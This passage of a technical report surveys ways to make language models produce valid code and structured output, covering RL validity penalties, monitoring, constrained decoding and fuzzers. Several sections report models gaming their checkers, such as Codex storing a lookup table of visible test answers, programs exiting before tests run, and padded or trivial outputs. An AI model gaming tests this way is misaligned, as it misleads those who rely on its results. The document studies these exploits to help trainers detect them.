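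On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the negative tests lowered the share of wrong outputs rejected from 22.2% to 19.1%. Removing the reward for verification raised that share to 29.4%, but fewer contracts verified than before reinforcement learning. The model had learned to write strict contracts that it couldn't prove. Both parts of the reward are therefore useful, although only 4.4% of the full version's attempts verified. Huang and colleagues did not measure the separate effect of the rule against empty contracts. The 58,256 negative tests cost about $250 to make.

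Weak starting models are particularly likely to learn shortcuts. *Kevin* (2025) trained models to write fast code for graphics processors. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied or called the existing implementation instead of writing its own. When all attempts to write new code failed, only these shortcuts earned a positive reward. GRPO gives a rare success a large advantage, just as it penalises a rare error heavily, so training strongly reinforced the shortcuts. Switching to a 32-billion-parameter model helped, but the larger model also learned to rewrite only the simple operations and leave the computationally intensive ones unchanged. A stricter check then gave zero reward to any answer that still used the existing library's operations.

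Rewarding validity alone may not keep outputs valid. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) trained a code-repair model with a reward based only on whether its repairs compiled. The compile rate rose sharply and then declined, while the share of repairs that compiled and behaved correctly stagnated or fell slightly. Adding a semantic reward improved correctness and made the compile rate more stable.

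### Testing whether an answer generalises

A perturbation test can expose shortcuts without access to the model's weights or reasoning. Helff and colleagues used their renaming check, described earlier, to catch existing models that list trains by name instead of finding a rule. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes with the original names but fails after every train and car is renamed.

A range of models from 2025 and earlier each attempted 1,000 problems. GPT-5 nano, a small model, took the shortcut of listing trains instead of stating a rule 368 times, compared with four times for the full GPT-5. With GPT-5 mini, the number rose from zero at low reasoning effort to more than 80 at high effort. Some answers disguised the list as a rule by naming individual cars instead of trains.

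Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in models trained without RLVR and concluded that the behaviour is specific to RLVR. The comparison is less clear, because two of the RLVR-trained models also took no shortcuts and the training methods of the GPT models are presumed. Their controlled training experiment, described earlier, is better evidence. With the original checker, the gap between the two scores appeared at about step 250 and reached about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10 by step 500.

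The same idea could work for structured output. If a model copies receipts into JSON, a trainer could change the total on a receipt and check whether the total in the JSON changes too. For code, running the program on new inputs does much the same.

### Checker errors and weak rules

All these outputs are false accepts when judged by what the trainer wanted, but the right repair depends on whether the checker misapplied its rule or correctly applied a rule that was too weak. In one exploit from *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a program exits with a success code before any of its tests run. A script that records this as a pass has misapplied its rule, because the program hasn't passed any tests.

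| Exploit | What the checker was supposed to establish | Did it apply that rule correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| One-line or blank Python | The code compiles | Yes |
| Returning 0 in Dafny | The program meets its contract | Yes |
| "ensures true" | The program meets its contract | Yes |
| Listing trains by name | Each listed train is in the right group | Yes |
| Web application that shows a blank page | The code compiles and has no common faults | Probably not, since some of the code was malformed |
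| Exiting before the tests | The program passes its tests | No |

Most of the documented exploits depend on a weak rule, so fixing every bug in the compiler or verifier would not have prevented them. The disassembler test set described earlier mainly finds rules that the script applies wrongly. To find a weak rule, a trainer can write the simplest output that would still pass and see what it scores. With ChatFuzz's formula, a long run of no-operation instructions scores very well.

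Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) made this kind of test quantitative in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. Their models explained why an access policy had allowed or blocked a request by citing some of the request's ten features, such as the user's role. The policies were simple enough for a program to work out exactly which features mattered, so the researchers could compare each explanation's true score with the scores from several flawed checkers.

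One flawed checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so an explanation that cited every feature always passed. In training, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in another. In the first run, the checker's score on held-out cases reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The explanations became shorter in words, so monitoring length would not have detected the padding. Training on the exact score instead raised it to 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs.

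Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each checker's selection error. They took pairs of explanations whose true quality differed and counted how often the checker scored the worse one higher, with a tie counting as half. The checker that encouraged padding had an error of 0.208. Another, which checked only whether the model named the right decision, had an error of 0.504, no better than chance. Training with that checker stalled instead of producing padding, because nearly every answer got full marks and the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps.

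The measurement did not predict how much damage to expect. In ten repetitions with other software, models and settings, training with the checker that encouraged padding always gave a lower true score than exact training. The difference was 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiments. The method is still useful for comparing checkers before training. A trainer could pair useful machine-code programs with useless ones and count how often the useless one gets the higher reward.

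### What to monitor

A few measures that need little compute can detect most of the distortions above, though no single measure detects them all. The trainer should record these measures before training and at regular intervals during it, using prompts held out from training.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Tokens or instructions per output, with the spread as well as the average | Much shorter than the starting model's valid outputs, or bunched at the minimum or maximum | Padding at a normal length |
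| Distinct outputs | Number of different outputs among 16 samples for one prompt | Many samples become identical | Trivial differences, such as new variable names |
| Syntax-tree size | Nodes per valid program, or filled fields per JSON document | Falls while length stays the same or rises | Elaborate code that does nothing useful |
| Instruction mix | Share of each operation across a batch | A few operations take over | A normal mix in a useless order |
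| Distance from the reference model | Average log of the policy's probability for a whole output divided by the reference model's | Far above what removing invalid outputs requires | A shortcut that the starting model already used often |
| Held-out task score | Tests, known answers or coverage that the reward does not use | Flat or falling while validity rises | Anything the held-out tests leave out |

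Length and tree size are most informative together. If both fall, the model is writing less. If length rises while tree size falls, the model is probably repeating itself, as happened with the KL penalty in Korbak and colleagues' experiments with prompts. Machine code has no syntax tree, but a script could count the instructions whose results a later instruction uses, which would give a run of no-operations a score of zero.

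Entropy can summarise the instruction mix as one number:

H = −Σ s × log(s)

Here s is each operation's share of the output. With natural logarithms, H is 1.39 when four operations have equal shares, and 0.17 when one has 97% and the others have 1% each. Kruszewski and colleagues used the same measure for the proof steps and known theorems that their models chose. Models with higher H generally solved more problems in 256 attempts but fewer on the first attempt.

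The target distribution provides a baseline for interpreting the distance from the reference model. Removing the invalid outputs from a model with validity rate v multiplies the probability of every valid output by 1/v, so the average log ratio is log(1/v). This is 0.58 for Korbak's model at 56% and 3.0 for a model at 5%. A policy that always writes the same function has a distance of 13.8 if the reference model would write that function once in a million samples. A distance far above log(1/v) means that training has changed much more than validity, which may be intentional if the reward also includes a task score. If the model is given prompts, the trainer should calculate the baseline for each prompt and average the results.

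The held-out task score is the most important measure and usually the most expensive. In an extreme example from *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward hacking by coding agents, OpenAI's Codex had to write a C compiler and could see some of the tests. It ran those test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and wrote a program that looked up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Codex was not in training at the time, but a reward based on the visible tests would have strongly reinforced that solution.

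An overall score can also hide a problem. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real access policies, the model that had learned to cite nearly everything got the highest combined score, because finding every relevant feature raised the score. Its precision, the share of cited features that mattered, tied for the lowest. Reporting the parts of a score separately makes such problems easier to see, as does reading a few dozen outputs at each checkpoint. Tan, for example, found all three shortcuts in the logs for just five problems.

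### Whether reward hacking spreads

A model that learns to exploit a checker might also start to behave badly elsewhere. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) reports this effect in models that learned to cheat on coding tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* used a similar design, with a prompt that described two possible cheats: exiting before the tests ran and writing the expected answers into the program. It reports that additional training on synthetic documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

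Neither study covers penalties for invalid output, so it's unclear how far the results apply to such penalties. Writing one-line functions because they compile more often is different from deliberately evading a test described in the prompt. A small model that writes only machine code also has few other behaviours that the problem could spread to. The risk seems more relevant to a general-purpose assistant trained to write code or JSON against a checker it can cheat, particularly if the assistant can run commands or edit files.

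## Other ways to get valid output, and when a penalty is worth its cost

A validity penalty requires a training run and only makes errors rarer. Other methods need less training or none, and some rule out invalid output altogether.

### Discarding invalid outputs

The simplest alternative to a penalty is to discard each output the checker rejects and sample again. If a share v of the outputs is valid and the attempts are independent, getting a valid one takes 1/v attempts on average.

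| Validity rate | Average attempts per valid output | Attempts for a 99% chance of a valid output |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 1.8 | 6 |
| 20% | 5 | 21 |
| 5% | 20 | 90 |
| 1% | 100 | 459 |

Hard prompts can sharply increase the average number of attempts needed to get a valid output. If half the prompts have a validity rate of 95% and the other half 5%, the average is 10.5 attempts, although the overall rate of 50% would suggest two.

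Resampling keeps the valid outputs in their original proportions, the result KL-DPG is trained to approximate. The model also can't learn to exploit the checker, because its weights never change. False accepts still occur, but they don't become more common.

Whether training saves compute overall depends on how many valid outputs the user needs. Suppose a run the size of ChatFuzz's disassembler stage, estimated earlier at 1.5 million completions, raised validity to 98%. If validity started at 56%, the run would save 0.77 attempts per valid output, so it would take about two million valid outputs to save as many completions as the run used. If validity started at 1%, it would take about 15,500. The true break-even points are higher because these figures leave out the compute used for the updates.

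### Masking forbidden tokens

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the steps of constrained decoding, which repeat for every token:

1. A parser reads the text so far and works out which tokens the grammar allows next.
2. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
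4. It picks the next token from those that remain.

Suppose a JSON schema requires the field "folds" to be true or false. The model gives "true" a probability of 0.3, "false" 0.1 and "yes" 0.6. The mask removes "yes", which leaves "true" with 0.75 and "false" with 0.25.

The grammar allows the output to end only when it is complete, so every finished output follows the grammar, but one that reaches the length limit first may still be broken. Finished output can also break rules that the grammar doesn't express. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026), a 32-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 TOML configuration files. Without a mask, 102 had errors, and 66 of those errors were conflicting keys, which the grammar could not rule out. With the mask, 6.6% of the files still failed.

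### How masking changes the mix of valid outputs

The mask checks only the next token, so it can allow one that usually leads to an error later. Suppose a model starts an instruction with either "lw" or "addi", and each has only one valid ending.

| First token | Its probability | Chance of the valid ending | Both together | Share after resampling | Share with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lw | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 50% | 90% |
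| addi | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 50% | 10% |

The model is equally likely to write either valid instruction, so resampling gives equal shares. The mask allows both first tokens and then forces the valid ending, so "lw" keeps its initial 90%. In general, if m₁, m₂ and so on are the total probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step, then:

masked probability of an output = original probability / (m₁ × m₂ × …)

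The mask therefore boosts an output most when the model had to be steered away from likely errors to reach it. *AdapTrack* (2025) derives the same distortion by comparing the probabilities of two valid outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) shows how severe it can be with an example in which 17 valid strings should be equally likely, but masking produces one of them half the time.

An exact correction would need the probability that each unfinished output will end up valid, which *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes as intractable to compute. The paper also reports that models sometimes repeat themselves endlessly when invalid tokens are masked, and that small models do this more often.

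A remedy that takes less compute is to let the model write an unconstrained draft before the mask applies. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures the distortion at each step as log(1/m), where m is the total probability the model gives to the allowed tokens. The distortion is 0.11 when m is 90% and 2.3 when m is 10%. A draft in the prompt can make the allowed tokens more likely, which reduces the distortion.

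### Extracting a grammar from a compiler

Masking requires a grammar, and new languages often lack one in a usable form. *Bootstrapping Fuzzers for Compilers of Low-Resource Language Dialects Using Language Models* (Vaidya, Böhme and D'Antoni, 2025) presents Germinator, a tool for testing compilers built with MLIR, a framework in which developers define small languages called dialects. MLIR developers usually declare each operation's syntax in a specification file, and Germinator translates these declarations into grammar rules. This worked directly for 82.8% of operations. For another 6.1%, a language model inferred the rule from examples in the compiler's tests. Where no rule was available, Germinator used a generic syntax that every dialect supports.

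A 7-billion-parameter model then wrote test programs under the grammar. The table compares this with two alternatives, averaged over six projects.

| Method | Correct syntax | Passes all the compiler's validity checks |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, discard and resample | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| Language model with a grammar mask | 100% | 14.1% |
| Random choices from the grammar | 100% | 0.01% |

Masking produced 1,000 usable programs in 6 minutes, while resampling took 107. Programs that failed the compiler's checks still counted as usable if a language model judged them plausible. Programs generated by random choices from the grammar almost never passed the checks beyond syntax, so correct syntax alone was of little use here.

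Masking may also have distorted the model's output. Among programs with correct syntax, a third of the resampled ones passed the deeper checks, compared with 14.1% of the masked ones. Averaging over six different projects could explain some of that gap. Masking still produced ten times as many fully valid programs per attempt as resampling did.

Germinator found 88 previously unknown bugs, of which developers had confirmed 40. One was a crash in the compiler's own checker, triggered by a valid but unusual loop that left out its loop variable. To test Germinator's programs separately from the rest of the tool, Vaidya and colleagues gave them to an existing fuzzer as starting inputs. Coverage of the Triton project rose from 4,500 lines to 6,800. When they instead added the same number of random programs from the grammar, coverage fell to 3,300.

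### Does masking make answers worse?

Recent studies seem to disagree. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking can't make the right answer less likely if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the grammar allows that answer. This follows from the formula above, since dividing a probability by a number no greater than 1 can't reduce it. Masking can still cause distortion, though. If "addi" is the right instruction in the earlier example, the model writes it correctly 9% of the time without a mask, 10% with one, and 50% with resampling.

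Their experiments on open models agree with the proof. In one task, a model had to join the last letters of several names, and a second model turned the first model's reasoning into a JSON answer. When one 9-billion-parameter model did the reasoning, masking the second step raised accuracy from 89.6% to 91.6%. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from masks that also described the answer, such as by requiring exactly four letters, so part of the benefit came from this extra information. Models often did worse when they had to reason inside a JSON field, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the prompt and output format, not the mask.

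The proof no longer applies when the mask rejects valid output. Biagiola and colleagues tested a mask for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checks. The mask did not support some valid features, including calls to functions defined later in the file. On the HumanEval problems, the 32-billion-parameter model passed the tests 82.3% of the time without the mask and 72.3% with it. In one program, a smaller model would have called its own function isPalindrome, defined further down, but the mask blocked the name after "is". The model instead wrote "isNaN", a built-in function that tests something else.

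Such false rejects were common. When the smallest model wrote without a mask, 4,231 of its programs compiled, and the masking checker rejected 982 of those. A false reject in a mask can do more immediate damage than one in a reward, because it forces the model to continue from text it would rarely have written.

The TOML experiments show how sensitive models can be to a small omission. The table gives the share of files that exactly matched the reference.

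| Model size | No mask | Complete grammar | Grammar that forbids a space before "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| 32 billion | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 80 billion | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the weakest model most, since that model made the most syntax errors. Forbidding one optional space ruined the largest model's output, mostly because the model ran out of time before finishing. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), strict JSON masking raised one weak model's accuracy from 0% to 75% but lowered that of Hermes-4-405B, a much larger model, from 92.5% to 35.0%. A trainer should therefore check that the grammar accepts known-good outputs, then test the mask on the actual model and task.

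### Using a mask with reinforcement learning

Biagiola and colleagues also tried to adapt models to the incomplete TypeScript mask. They trained with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 if the masking checker accepted a program and 0 otherwise, and then measured how often programs passed their tests.

| Model and test collection | With mask, before → after | Without mask, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, HumanEval | 32.0% → 32.1% | 35.7% → 32.8% |
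| 2 billion, MBPP | 44.9% → 46.6% | 50.4% → 48.5% |
| 32 billion, HumanEval | 72.3% → 77.6% | 82.3% → 82.0% |
| 32 billion, MBPP | 70.1% → 76.3% | 79.5% → 80.1% |

Training made the mask less harmful, especially for the larger model, but masked output never did as well as the original model's unmasked output. Without the mask, the smaller model also got worse at writing correct programs, although more of its programs compiled. The training problems came from the same collections as the test problems, so the gains may be smaller on problems from other sources. Fixing the mask would probably have been better than training a model to work around it.

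When a mask enforces a complete grammar, every sampled output is valid, so a validity penalty never applies and the reward can be based on meaning. In *GrammarRL*, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on three tasks, including translation from English into the written labels used for sign language. For each input, the model produced three masked samples and one candidate from a search for high-probability outputs. A frozen copy of the model then scored how likely each output was given the input, and how likely the input was given the output. The second score discourages generic answers that could fit any input.

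Performance rose by an average of 9.8 points over the same models with a mask but no training. Training on either score alone sometimes made the model worse than before, while training on the combination improved it in all nine comparisons. Tuccio and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and changing the grammar would require retraining. Their result still suggests that when a mask is available, reinforcement learning is useful for improving the choice among valid outputs.

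### Training on valid examples

Supervised training can do much of what a penalty does. In the *SO-Bench* experiments, it raised schema compliance more than reinforcement learning did with the same number of examples. The hobbyist got the Z80 model to work only after returning to imitation learning.

If no suitable examples exist, the trainer can sample the model, keep the outputs that the checker accepts and train on those. The accepted samples follow the same distribution as outputs from resampling, so in principle this preserves variety. When valid outputs are rare, the method requires many attempts. At a validity rate of 5%, collecting 10,000 examples takes about 200,000. The model also doesn't learn from the rejected outputs.

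A program can also write the examples. GenHuzz and GoldenFuzz both began with randomly generated instructions. For GoldenFuzz, Wu and colleagues trained on 10 million of them, which took about an hour on one graphics processor. Training on random instructions teaches a model how to write individual instructions, but not how to combine them into a program that runs.

### GoldenFuzz: learning from preferred and rejected blocks

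To teach GoldenFuzz how instructions fit together, Wu and colleagues used preference pairs, each with a better output and a worse one. The better output could be a block of six instructions that ran without an exception, and the worse one could be a block that had invalid syntax or ended the program early with an instruction such as "ret".

The training method, SimPO (simple preference optimization), scores each block by the model's own average log probability per token, multiplied by 10. It then minimises:

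loss = −log σ(score of preferred − score of rejected − 0.8)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the average log probabilities are −0.50 for the preferred block and −0.55 for the rejected one, the scores differ by 0.5. That is less than the margin of 0.8, so the loss is fairly high, at 0.85. Raising the difference to 2 would cut the loss to 0.26. Averaging over tokens prevents a block from scoring higher just because it is longer or shorter.

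This method has no penalty weight, because the checker only decides which block is better. It also needs no value model or reference model. But the multiplier and the margin still need tuning, and forming a pair requires at least one success and one failure. Short blocks make successes more common. If each instruction has a 5% chance of causing a failure, a block of six instructions succeeds 74% of the time and a block of 30 succeeds 21% of the time. Wu and colleagues found that blocks of 30 instructions gave lower coverage, and sometimes the model produced no valid blocks.

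Wu and colleagues warn that preference training may also collapse, with repeated updates narrowing the model's output until it can no longer write correct syntax. To prevent this, they used a very low learning rate and kept a store of recent pairs so that each update also drew on older examples.

In the second stage, the pairs depended on coverage of the simulated chip. GoldenFuzz reached higher coverage than ChatFuzz and Cascade on three processors, apart from one tie, using tests of only 30 instructions. Wu and colleagues report five new vulnerabilities in open-source processors and two in a commercial one. One of the five emerged while they were discussing two others with the processor's developers.

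### HiFuzz: building valid programs

A validity penalty is unnecessary if a generator emits only legal units, such as valid instructions. For RISC-V, the generator can choose an operation and suitable registers from a table and leave the encoding to an assembler, so every resulting word is a valid instruction. Making the whole generated program run properly takes more work, because jumps and memory accesses need legal addresses.

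HiFuzz, the 2026 fuzzer by Wang and colleagues, uses a generator based on Cascade to handle these details. Reinforcement learning only steers the generator, through two policies that are not language models. One policy chooses among 1,375 layouts, which set properties such as the amount of memory and the number of blocks. The other uses PPO to choose the mix of instruction types in each block. The generator then picks the instructions, and a final check confirms that every jump and memory access stays within the program's own regions.

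In 24 hours on the Rocket processor, HiFuzz covered 1,102,343 control-register states, compared with 740,329 for Cascade, and used fewer than half as many tests. Across Rocket and BOOM, it found 30 of 60 planted bugs and Cascade found 26. Most of the coverage gain came from the design of the rewards. Without two of them, one for unfamiliar blocks and one that favoured neglected parts of the chip, HiFuzz covered 777,916 states, only 5% more than Cascade, which chooses at random. Wang and colleagues did not average the coverage results over repeated runs.

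The GoldenFuzz and HiFuzz evaluations compared whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of how each fuzzer achieves validity. The fuzzers also differ from their rivals in how they represent programs, what they reward and how long their tests are. The HiFuzz ablation tested only the rewards, and neither project compared its method with a penalty in an otherwise identical system. The results show that a strong fuzzer can use either preference pairs or construction, but not which is better.

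Constructing valid output requires somebody to write a generator, which can't produce anything they left out. HiFuzz, for example, doesn't cover the instructions that processor cores use to coordinate access to memory. If testers want to see how the chip handles illegal instructions, the generator also has to be written to include them.

### When to use a penalty

ChatFuzz probably didn't need its penalty to get valid instructions. Its instructions are fixed 32-bit words, so a mask could have enforced the disassembler's rules exactly, and an assembler could have done so without any distortion. A penalty is more useful when the rule depends on the whole output and no program can reliably check an unfinished one, as with many compiler errors. It also makes sense when the user needs enough outputs to justify the training, or can't run a mask or checker where the model will be used.

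If reinforcement learning is already under way to improve usefulness, adding a fast checker takes little extra computation, although the penalty can still distort the output. The table lists suggestions for what to try first, with thresholds that are rough judgements.

| Type of constraint | Starting validity rate | Checker cost | Need for diversity | Try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Above 50%, even on hard prompts | Low | Any | Discard and resample |
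| Complete grammar or schema | Any | Low for each token | Low or moderate | Constrained decoding, after a free draft if the task needs reasoning |
| Legal units that a program can assemble | Any | Any | Any that the generator can cover | Construction, with reinforcement learning to choose among legal options |
| Rule about the whole output, such as compiling | 5–50% | Low | Low or moderate | A validity penalty, with limits on length and a KL penalty |
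| Rule about the whole output | 5–50% | Low | High | Supervised training on accepted samples, or KL-DPG |
| Rule that requires a slow simulation or proof | 5–50% | High | Moderate | Preference pairs, reusing stored verdicts |
| Rule about the whole output | Below 5% | Any | Any | Supervised training on valid examples, then measure again |
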